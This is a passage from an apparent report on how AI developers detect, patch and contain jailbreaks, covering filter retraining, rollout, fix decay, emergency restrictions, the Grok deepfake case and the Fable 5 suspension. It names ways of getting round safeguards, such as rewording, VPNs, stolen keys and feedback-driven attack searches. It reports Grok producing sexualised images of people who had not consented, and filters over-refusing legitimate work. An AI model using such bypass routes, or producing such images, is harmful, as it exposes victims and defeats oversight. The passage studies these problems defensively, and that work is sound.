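Designs differ in what they store. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that adds stored examples of safe behaviour to the main model's prompt, and examines how few examples it needs to stop a new attack. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes storing a model's internal activity during an attack, which is quicker to search than text. New samples go into a short-term memory first, and only novel attacks or high-quality samples move to the permanent store. This reduces the risk that one bad sample affects later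 decisions.

A store can't contain an attack that nobody has seen, and Ming and colleagues argue that systems that rely on one also generalise weakly to variants, though the evidence is mixed. *RePD* (2024), which tested an early system, reports that attacks missing from the store succeeded somewhat more often than stored ones, but less than 15% of the time. That system also breaks each request into parts before the model answers, which gives some protection even when the store has no match.

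Stored attacks can also make a filter too cautious. If the library's store contains several jailbreaks that mention a book club, the filter may block requests from real book clubs, because it has examples of what to block but none of what to allow. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each attack with the conditions under which a similar request is harmless. It organises the records by the attack's strategy instead of its subject, so one record can cover many subjects.

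When a request arrives, the system retrieves similar records, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to decide. In tests with AI agents, the system refused 7–14% of harmless requests, compared with 28–53% for other defences with adaptive memories and 73–85% for fixed ones. The harmless requests closely resembled harmful ones, so refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary traffic.

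Choi and colleagues also tested the system by leaving one type of attack out of its initial store, then letting it learn from a stream of those attacks. Learning improved F1 in 11 of 12 such tests, by up to 13.4 points for chatbots and 32.2 points for agents. These scores are not comparable with those for AdaptiveGuard or Lattice because the team defined F1 differently. Their F1 combined the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests allowed, so a guard that blocked everything would score zero.

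In the tests, each harmful request came with a harmless counterpart, and the system was told whether it had judged both correctly. A developer might not have this information. In deployment, someone would first have to notice that a jailbreak had succeeded, then find or write a suitable counterpart. The system automatically checks the format of new records, whether they are duplicates, and the size of the store, but not how many ordinary requests a new record would block. A developer would need to test that before relying on the record.

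## Getting a fix into service and keeping it working

Retraining a filter is only one step in fixing a jailbreak. Engineers also have to confirm the threat, check the new training data, test the retrained filter on older threats and harmless requests, and deploy it to every user. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has run most of these steps automatically since April 2026, and Ming and colleagues report how long they take. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor and the lead author did the research as an intern there, so the timings are largely the company's account of its own product.

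### How Sangfor updates its filter

The filter is a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) that labels each exchange as harmful or harmless. Sangfor's security staff look for new jailbreak techniques in customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They search manually because new techniques vary too much for software to detect reliably.

Software helps more with harmful subjects that the filter has never learned about, such as advice on gambling. It gives each conversation x a novelty score:

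s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers that represents the conversation's meaning, and the sum runs over the ten most similar conversations x′ in the training data. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A conversation scores 0.1 if its ten cosines average 0.9, and 0.6 if they average 0.4.

The system scores every training conversation against the others and sets the threshold at the score that 99% of them fall below. About 1% of familiar traffic would still exceed it, so the system groups similar conversations and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations. Staff then decide whether the group reflects a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. In practice, Sangfor learns of most gaps in the filter from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests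 getting through.

Once staff confirm a threat, they describe it, including where harmless requests begin, and attach at least 30 examples. This is one of only two steps that involve people, and Ming and colleagues keep it manual because that makes the training data harder to poison. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes another filter, for which people also review misclassified traffic before it leads to any changes. A wrongly blocked request may reflect a change in the product, which only a person can easily tell from an attack.

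Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful, usually split evenly between Chinese and English. This is a version of proliferation that adds harmless samples resembling the harmful ones. For a jailbreak technique, the models also put harmless requests into the same unusual form, so the filter learns that the form alone doesn't make a request harmful. For a new subject, the harmless samples cover that subject too, such as advice on avoiding gambling. Automatic checks send samples with the wrong label back for rewriting.

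Next, the system classifies every sample eight times with the filter currently in service. A sample counts as hard if the filter misclassifies it even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower. The system keeps all the hard samples and adds some easy ones. It adds half as many easy samples as there are hard ones for the label the filter already handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

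Suppose the library's filter usually misclassifies a new trick as an innocent question. 1,000 harmful samples are hard for it to classify, but only 400 harmless ones are. With extra easy samples added, the new training set would contain 1,250 harmful samples and 600 harmless ones. Without them, the filter would train mainly on attacks it had missed and might start to block too much.

The system trains a new filter on these samples and all the earlier ones. The new filter goes into service if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any older threat. If it scores below 90% on the new threat, the system goes back to writing samples. For results in between, it runs a round of corrective training. After two failures, a person takes over, which is the second point where people take part.

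### What the timings and results cover

A normal round takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate samples, three to check and rebalance them, and six to train the filter. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed corrective training, which brought the total to about 24 hours. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. A normal round therefore takes about 18% to 40% of the manual time, and the team's estimate of roughly a fifth applies only to the slowest manual cases.

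The measured time starts when staff begin to confirm the threat, so it excludes the time needed to notice the jailbreak and collect 30 examples, as well as the release review after training. These omissions could matter more than the time saved. In the earlier illustration, where the number of users starts at ten and doubles daily, 30 uses accumulate after about 1.6 days. If staff noticed every use and began a 16-hour round as soon as they had 30 examples, the round would end after about 56 user-days of misuse. Two more days for review and rollout would raise the total to about 265.

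Between April and June 2026, 15 threats required an update. For 14 of them, the system produced a new filter that passed Sangfor's own test without a person taking over. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the samples handle poorly. Passing the test doesn't show how often attacks succeeded afterwards. The system also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not help with a jailbreak spread over several messages.

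The team gives detection and false-positive rates for only two of the threats:

| Threat | Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling advice | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Gambling advice | Updated | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreak | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play jailbreak | Updated | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The gambling update fixed a real gap. The role-play update hardly improved detection, because the original filter already caught nearly every attack. It mainly stopped the filter from blocking harmless role-play, which is valuable but isn't what most people would call closing a threat. The harmless test requests included some that the filter had wrongly flagged and some that staff wrote to be difficult, so false positives should be rarer in ordinary traffic.

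For the other four threats, the team reports only F1, which rose from 22–73% to 96–99%. It also tested the filter on three sets of attacks reproduced from published research. These sets contained only harmful requests, so the share that the filter caught can be calculated as F1/(2 − F1). By that calculation, the final filter caught 89%, 94% and 86% of them, up from 60%, 70% and 56%, and missed 6–14%. These figures are a better guide to how well the fix handles versions from other sources.

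### Releasing the fix to every user

Before putting a new filter into service, a developer can run it in shadow deployment, where it checks real traffic while the old filter still decides what to block. Staff can then count the requests the new filter would have blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an improved version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic in such a test, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be 500 flags instead of 3,800. Some flagged requests may be real attacks, so there could be fewer false positives than flags.

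Engineers can then switch the filter on for a small share of users and extend it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a faulty filter but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. In the illustration, a fix that is ready on day 7 but covers only 10% of users for its first day would add about 1,400 user-days of misuse to the earlier 1,725. The developer could reduce this by starting with the accounts whose logs show the jailbreak.

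The fix also has to cover every route to the model. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the company's safeguards in 2025 and found configuration errors that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier would not have fixed those errors.

Cloud services that resell a model give users more ways to reach it, and their safeguards may differ from the developer's. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to document how its models meet the same standard on partners' systems, but Anthropic keeps that document confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check how quickly a fix reaches customers who use the model through another company.

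If the new filter blocks too much or breaks something else, engineers need to be able to restore the previous version. Sangfor trains each version from the same base model instead of adjusting the current filter, so it can do this without carrying over any of the faulty training. Restoring the old filter also lets the jailbreak work again, so the developer may need to restrict access temporarily while it works on another fix.

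### What can be shortened in an emergency

Some steps cost more to skip than others. The hours in the table are Sangfor's.

| Step | Possible shortcut | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect at least 30 examples | Start from one or a few | The description may fit only some versions |
| Generate about 4,000 samples (5 hours) | Generate fewer | The filter misses more variants |
| Check and rebalance samples (3 hours) | Check labels but skip rebalancing | A larger training set, with little loss of accuracy |
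| Train a new filter (6 hours) | Make a small update to the current one | Somewhat weaker protection |
| Test older threats and harmless requests | Test only the new jailbreak | An old gap reopens, or ordinary work stops |
| Release in stages | Release to everyone after a short shadow test | A fault reaches all users at once |

Rebalancing seems the safest step to drop. When Ming and colleagues trained filters on all the samples, F1 was 97.3% for gambling, against 98.6% with rebalancing, and 98.5% for role-play, against 98.4%. Rebalancing mainly helps by making the training set smaller. However, training only on the hard samples raised false positives for gambling from 1.5% to 8.8% and cut detection from 99% to 90%, so a developer in a hurry should train on all the samples.

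A small update may also be acceptable for a few days, until a fully trained filter can replace it. AdaptiveGuard, which makes such updates, was sometimes faster than Sangfor's system but had a lower final F1 score on all six threats. For the three jailbreak techniques, the gap was only about three to four points.

Even a one-hour shadow test is useful on a busy service. A service with a million requests a day receives about 42,000 an hour. A filter that flags 0.05% of those would flag about 21, and one that flags twice as many would flag about 42, a difference that staff would probably notice. They could still miss a fault that affects only one language, or only a profession that rarely uses the service at that hour.

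Skipping the tests on older threats and harmless requests is harder to justify, since Anthropic's whole evaluation takes two hours at most.

### How quickly large developers respond

Large developers publish few response times for jailbreaks. Anthropic estimated that it can often adjust a classifier in one to ten days, but gave no dates for individual fixes. In 2026, it promised to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, but set no limit on how long confirming the severity or completing the fix may take. It was also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI describes a 24-hour response programme for GPT-6 Astra, also without a deadline.

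Reports give repair times for three flaws in OpenAI's agents. In 2025, the American government's testers combined two ordinary software weaknesses with an attack on the AI model and could take over a user's ChatGPT Agent session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of the report. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity disclosed a second flaw on 4 June and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. The security company Aurascape reported a third flaw on 4 August 2025. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and took up to two weeks to fix it.

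These three times start when the report arrives, so they leave out any earlier use of the flaw. They are also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because engineers can sometimes fix an agent by changing ordinary code, without training a classifier to recognise new wording.

OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute is a closer comparison. From May to August 2025, the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. The teams met about once a week and worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led to further classifier training, and others to changes in the product or in how OpenAI enforced its rules. The weekly meetings suggest a fairly short cycle, but OpenAI doesn't say how long any single fix took.

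Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published comparable times for jailbreaks. No large developer appears to publish full exposure windows, which would be more useful than retraining times because they would include the delays before a report arrives and after training ends.

### How a fix decays

Attackers start testing a new filter as soon as it goes into service. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, someone passed all eight levels within six days, according to The Decoder. By then, participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Criminals who put in the same effort might not need much longer to break a filter.

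Criminals work under worse conditions than invited testers. By the end of its work with OpenAI, the AI Security Institute needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many moderation alerts in the process. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute. It expects that such alerts would eventually get a real attacker banned, although a ban matters less to someone who can cheaply buy another account.

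A good fix can also stop attacks that people haven't written yet. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tested its defences and split them by date. After it trained a classifier on variants of the earlier attacks, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. The people who wrote the later attacks were not trying to beat the updated classifier, so the test doesn't show how long a fix lasts once attackers can study it.

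Later updates can weaken an older fix even if attackers do nothing. Sangfor's first update enabled the filter to recognise harmful requests in classical Chinese, and the next five dealt with other threats. On the published version of the classical-Chinese attack, the calculated share of requests caught was 89% after the first update, then 85%, 95%, 90%, 87% and 89%. These changes show no clear trend, but a developer that tested the fix only after the third update would have missed the fall to 87% two updates later.

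On Sangfor's own tests, every threat the filter had learned finished less than one point below its best F1. Those tests come from the same customers' traffic as the examples the training data was based on, which may explain why the scores look steadier. Sangfor's release rule could also allow a slow decline, because it compares each new filter only with the previous one. A filter could lose four points on an old threat in each of five rounds and still pass every time. A fixed minimum score for each old threat would prevent this. OpenAI's reruns of old jailbreaks serve a similar purpose.

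Repeated updates can also make a classifier block more harmless requests. In Anthropic's test, the update raised the share of advanced biology exam questions that the classifier blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. If each update added the same 3.6 percentage points, five updates would raise the share from 17.9% to about 36%. Anthropic expects more examples of harmless advanced biology to reduce the problem. Its new classifier for Fable 5 also blocks more ordinary coding requests.

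Loosening a filter can take longer than tightening it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and announced a more permissive classifier in August 2026. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, preparing new training data, retraining, and checking that the classifier still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic chose the original block deliberately at launch, but users affected by a hurried patch could face a similar wait.

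Retraining also takes longer as fixes accumulate. Sangfor keeps roughly 2,000 to 2,800 new samples per threat and handled 15 threats in two months. At that rate, a year of updates would add between 180,000 and 250,000 samples, about as many as the 200,000 records used to train the original filter. Because each update retrains the filter on all the data, training might then take about 12 hours instead of six.

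Developers can offset some of this decay by searching for new weaknesses themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks that the company runs on its own browser agent so that engineers can repair flaws before criminals use them. Developers could test a new jailbreak filter the same way before releasing it, though the automated attacker may not find every method that works.

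### What a patch doesn't reach

A developer can't update a model or filter that someone has already downloaded. Ming and colleagues tested eight freely available filters on the classical-Chinese jailbreak, and the filters' F1 scores ranged from 16% to 93%. A company that runs one of the weaker filters remains exposed until the publisher releases a better version and the company installs it.

Old versions of a hosted model are easier to protect because they still run on machines that the developer controls. But the developer has to apply the fix to each version, and may have to test it on each one separately. The tool that Trim, the Russian-speaking criminal, launched in June 2026 relied on Claude Opus, so a new classifier that guarded only Fable 5 would not have affected it. Anthropic plans to keep an inventory of the models across its products and check that each still has its classifiers,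 monitoring and access controls.

A classifier fix also doesn't apply to the vetted organisations that Anthropic exempts from its classifiers, or to anyone who steals one of their access keys. The company therefore pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, especially on markets where criminals sell them. The effective fix for a stolen key is to cancel it.

An update can't take back answers people already have. How much this matters depends on how long they need the model's help. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological or chemical weapon. If so, a fix in the first week would interrupt most of the work. But Anthropic acknowledges that a person might get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without the model. Someone who asked ten questions an hour would have 40 answers after four hours, long before even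 a 16-hour update was ready.

After that, the developer can only act on what its logs contain. Staff can search them for the jailbreak, identify the accounts that received dangerous answers, and close those accounts. Anthropic's policy also mentions referring cases to law enforcement where appropriate and keeping the logs needed to do so.

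## Temporary restrictions and what each one stops

A developer can often restrict a hosted model within minutes, while engineers work on a fix, but the restriction usually affects people who have never seen the jailbreak.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on the way security teams handle computer break-ins. It sorts the main options into five classes: limiting who can use a model, how often they can use it, which capabilities or features they can use, or what they can use it for, and shutting the model down. It calls a restriction "containment" and a lasting fix "remediation".

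The table lists the options most relevant to jailbreaks, roughly from mildest to most severe. The speeds apply only if the developer has already built the controls.

| Restriction | How fast it can start | What it reduces | How people evade it | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit | At once | Uses per person | Several accounts, or patience | Heavy users |
| Account suspension | At once, for accounts that staff have found | Number of users | A new or stolen account | People whom the developer suspects wrongly |
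| Wider safety margin | At once, plus a check on harmless traffic | Success of each attempt | Rewording until something passes | People whose work resembles misuse |
| Weaker model for flagged requests | At once, if the weaker model is running | What a flagged request can achieve | Avoiding the flag | The same people, though they still get an answer |
| Switching off a feature | At once, if it has its own switch | All use of that feature | Another product that still has it | Everyone who uses the feature |
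| Paid or identity-checked access | At once for existing members, slower for new ones | Number of users | Paying, or a stolen account | People who can't pay or won't show identification |
| Regional block | At once | Number of users in one place | Appearing to be elsewhere | Everyone in that place |
| Full suspension | At once | All use of the hosted model | Moving to another model | Everyone |

None of these measures stops people from sharing a jailbreak on sites the developer doesn't run. They may still slow its spread, since people have less reason to share one they can't get to work.

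### Rate limits and suspensions

Rate limits are most useful against harms that need volume, such as spam, and against automated searches for jailbreaks. CNAS describes a search method from February 2026 that gradually improves an attack by using the model's responses as feedback. Limiting requests should slow such a search. Rate limits do little against someone who needs only a few answers. For example, a person who needs 40 answers could get them all in one day under a daily limit of 50.

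Suspending an account removes one user completely but also alerts them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security staff sometimes leave an attacker connected for a while to learn who they are and what they want. Doing this with a jailbreak could let the user collect further dangerous answers, unless staff quietly moved the account to a weaker model.

Microsoft limited the length of conversations with the chatbot in its Bing search engine soon after launching it in February 2023. Researchers and journalists had got the chatbot to give emotional replies and reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* says the strange tone took "a lot of prompting" to produce and mentions chats that lasted two hours.

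On 17 February, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the chatbot lost the earlier conversation. The cap would stop a jailbreak that needs eight messages in one session, but a user could still send a single-message jailbreak 50 times a day.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* defended the cap with usage data. The vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure doesn't show how many people the cap affected, because it covers only conversations far longer than the new five-turn limit. Even if Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, 50 messages would be 25 turns.

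Users objected, and Microsoft raised the cap after a few days to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports limits of 20 turns per session and 200 per day by 25 March. The April edition of Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) still listed a turn limit among the safeguards. Microsoft does not appear to have published how often the problem occurred before and after the cap, so the case is better evidence of how fast a developer can impose and adjust a limit than of how much the limit prevents.

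### The safety margin

A classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter without retraining, so a developer can do it while engineers are still collecting examples of the jailbreak. The classifier will also block more harmless requests. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones.

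An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the downside can grow. Suppose the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of requests that use a new jailbreak form the same curve around an average of 2. The service receives a million harmless requests a day.

| Threshold | Jailbreak attempts blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per day |
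| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 1,350 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 22,750 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 158,700 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 blocks another 34% of jailbreak attempts, but also about 21,000 more harmless requests a day. Lowering it from 2 to 1 blocks a further 34% of attempts, but also about 136,000 more harmless requests a day, because the threshold is then close to the scores of most harmless requests. Even at a threshold of 1, someone who tries ten independent rewordings has an 82% chance of getting at least one through. If the jailbreak made the classifier score harmful requests just like harmless ones, every threshold would block the same share of both, and the developer would need a different restriction.

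Developers also set a margin before release. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any of its earlier launches, knowing this would frustrate users. The margin limits what a minor jailbreak can achieve, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier mostly unblocks requests that were probably harmless anyway. A stronger jailbreak may get past the margin and unblock harmful tasks. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor, though it was judging its own product.

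A margin hinders particular kinds of work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and describes how it wants Fable 5's classifiers to treat each one.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test break-ins, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
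| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

Much of the disruption falls on security staff, since their everyday work resembles an attacker's. If Anthropic widened the margin in an emergency, the classifiers would block more of the work in the last two rows. A developer can reduce this disruption by widening the margin for only one subject, or only for accounts it already considers risky, as OpenAI can do with GPT-6 Astra's adjustable refusal boundary.

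Reversing the change is also quick, because the developer doesn't have to retrain the classifier as Anthropic did to loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing it. Flagged requests to Fable 5, for example, go to Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, in which classifiers send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

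Such a fallback removes only the advantage of the stronger model. The criminal who calls himself Trim built his website scanner partly with Opus 4.8, which can still help an attacker if its own safeguards fail. The fallback also works only when a classifier flags the request, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifier still reaches the stronger model. In an emergency, a developer can avoid relying on the classifier by moving whole accounts, or everyone, to the older model.

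OpenAI has moved whole accounts to a weaker model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that repeated flags could send all of a user's requests to that model until the user joined a verification programme or the restriction ended. Vaughan, who writes a blog about OpenAI's programming tools, also cites dozens of reports from developers who say the classifier flagged legitimate work. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, which would limit a mistake's effect to one request.

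Some users may have fallbacks much more often than the average rate suggests. Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. A rate of 5% could mean that every user has a fallback in one session in 20, or that one user in 20 can hardly use the stronger model at all.

Reports from specialists suggest that the burden is uneven. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development because a large fraction of such questions may go to an Opus model.

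### xAI's restrictions on Grok

In January 2026, xAI tried several restrictions within a week. Users of the social network X had been asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and some children to sexualise them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that researchers found Grok was producing thousands of such images an hour. Grok often complied with plain requests, so users didn't need a jailbreak. But many requests and images appeared in public replies, so anyone who saw them could copy the wording.

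On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. X has subscribers' names and card details, and the technology site TechSpot presumed that people X could identify would be more careful. But people who didn't pay could still make images in the separate Grok app. Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* quotes a test by The Verge, which found that free users could also still reach the editing tools on X itself, though not by replying to Grok in public.

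On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying users too. X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW. A regional block relies on where a user appears to be, so people can get around it with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country.

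X also promised to remove posts containing non-consensual nudity, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. This measure and the limit on public replies were the most likely to slow copying, because they left fewer examples to imitate.

The announced block did not work reliably at first. The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports the next day that users could still undress people in photographs, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the block was easy to bypass.

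Nine Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* carries the results:

| Dates of test | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
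| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

Reuters couldn't determine whether the rate was lower in the later test because xAI had changed something or by chance. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, samples of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical requests, so stronger safeguards were possible.

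Reuters also found that Grok's public account no longer produced nearly as many images. The restrictions therefore seem to have reduced casual, public use much more than they reduced private users' success with the chatbot. The tests measured success rates, not the number of images, so they can't show how much misuse the restrictions prevented.

Some governments responded before the Reuters results were available. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, called X's announcement "a welcome development", and officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission was more cautious and opened an investigation into X on 26 January.

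Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. This is weaker evidence of what Grok would still produce than the Reuters tests, because the images may date from before the restrictions and the guides may no longer work.

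### Preparing restrictions in advance

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a developer can act quickly only if it has settled most questions before the emergency. They want it to identify plausible incidents, set thresholds for a response, assign each job in a written plan, train staff to use it, and arrange substitutes for customers who depend on the model. In one of their examples, a developer holds an emergency meeting after evidence emerges that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer then limits the model to customers with safety-critical uses and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has a fix.

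The plan also has to establish who can order a restriction. Software should make some decisions automatically, such as stopping an answer that describes a new pathogen, because a person would act too late. For slower decisions, O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. In one of their invented scenarios, a model begins to malfunction while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it off under the existing plan.

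If false alarms are frequent, staff start to ignore alerts, and automatic restrictions interrupt the service needlessly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

Even a well-prepared developer may hesitate to restrict access, because doing so can break customers' products, reduce revenue and breach contracts that guarantee service. A cautious company may also lose customers to a less cautious competitor. It may see little point in restricting its model if freely downloadable ones will soon have the same capabilities.

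Withdrawing a model causes less disruption when few products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products rely on it.

Under the proposed framework, contracts would allow restrictions and make exceptions to uptime guarantees, so a developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The cost of refunds should be clear before release, and companies could pool large losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The framework relies on practice in other industries and on hypothetical cases, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that any particular restriction works.

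Later proposals include a similar range of options. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats restrictions as one of several layers of defence, and says they depend on continuous logging and monitoring. CNAS also recommends action outside the model. For example, if a jailbreak helps people carry out cyberattacks, the government can help likely targets strengthen their systems. This can protect them even when a restriction comes too late to keep the answers from an attacker.

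### What makes a narrow restriction possible

A developer can avoid restricting most users only if it can tell users apart and control what each group receives. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't check users' nationality. The programmes that give verified security staff freer use of AI models already have many of the controls needed for a narrower response.

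OpenAI began such a programme on 5 February 2026. A request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to attack it, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains. The programme therefore considers who is asking as well as what they ask. By May it had the following tiers, according to Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*:

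| Users | Model | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | GPT-5.5 with standard refusals | None |
| Verified individuals | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for defensive work | Identity check |
| Approved organisations | The same, for a whole team | Request through an OpenAI representative |
| Invited researchers | GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model | Invitation only |

With tiers like these, a developer could respond to a cyber jailbreak by tightening the safeguards for unverified users while verified defenders kept working. If the jailbreak worked only on the most permissive model, the developer could restrict that model alone.

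Separate switches allow narrower restrictions. In Daybreak, a later OpenAI programme, an administrator enables access for a specific user or project, and OpenAI lets people in its programming app turn on reduced refusals for a single request. A developer with such controls could withdraw the option from one project without interrupting the rest of a customer's work.

An identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, and criminals have a reason to steal verified accounts. Vaughan reports that from 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most capable cyber models to turn on stronger account security. OpenAI lists hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login, among its checks for individual Daybreak members.

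Attackers could get around a restriction that limits access to approved customers by stealing those customers' accounts. In another hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, users get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but shuts off everyone because it decides that attackers could break into the approved accounts.

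Verification is also less useful if the developer can't see what people do afterwards. OpenAI says it may limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who reach the models through another company's platform, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. Some of those customers, such as security firms that handle their clients' unpublished flaws, may have good reasons for confidentiality.

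Some legitimate users dislike the checks. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer who pays $2,400 a year complained about having to provide government identification and a selfie video. That is only one complaint, but OpenAI accepts that the programme may not suit everyone. It also helps to verify users before a restriction begins, because those who apply later may have to wait while many others apply at once.

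Customers can handle a restriction more easily if they have a backup and advance warning. O'Brien and colleagues want customers in critical fields to maintain a backup, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In an emergency, the developer would contact those customers first. However, a backup model that can process less text at once will fail on a customer's longest prompts.

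Customers' software also needs to detect when a restriction has taken effect. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic began returning machine-readable codes with refusals two days after Fable 5's release, so that a program could recognise a block and switch to its backup. Without such a signal, a customer may not notice that a weaker model is answering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered them.

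## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and shut it off for everyone three days later, after the US government objected to a jailbreak. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with a new classifier. The company and the government never agreed on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

### From release to shutdown

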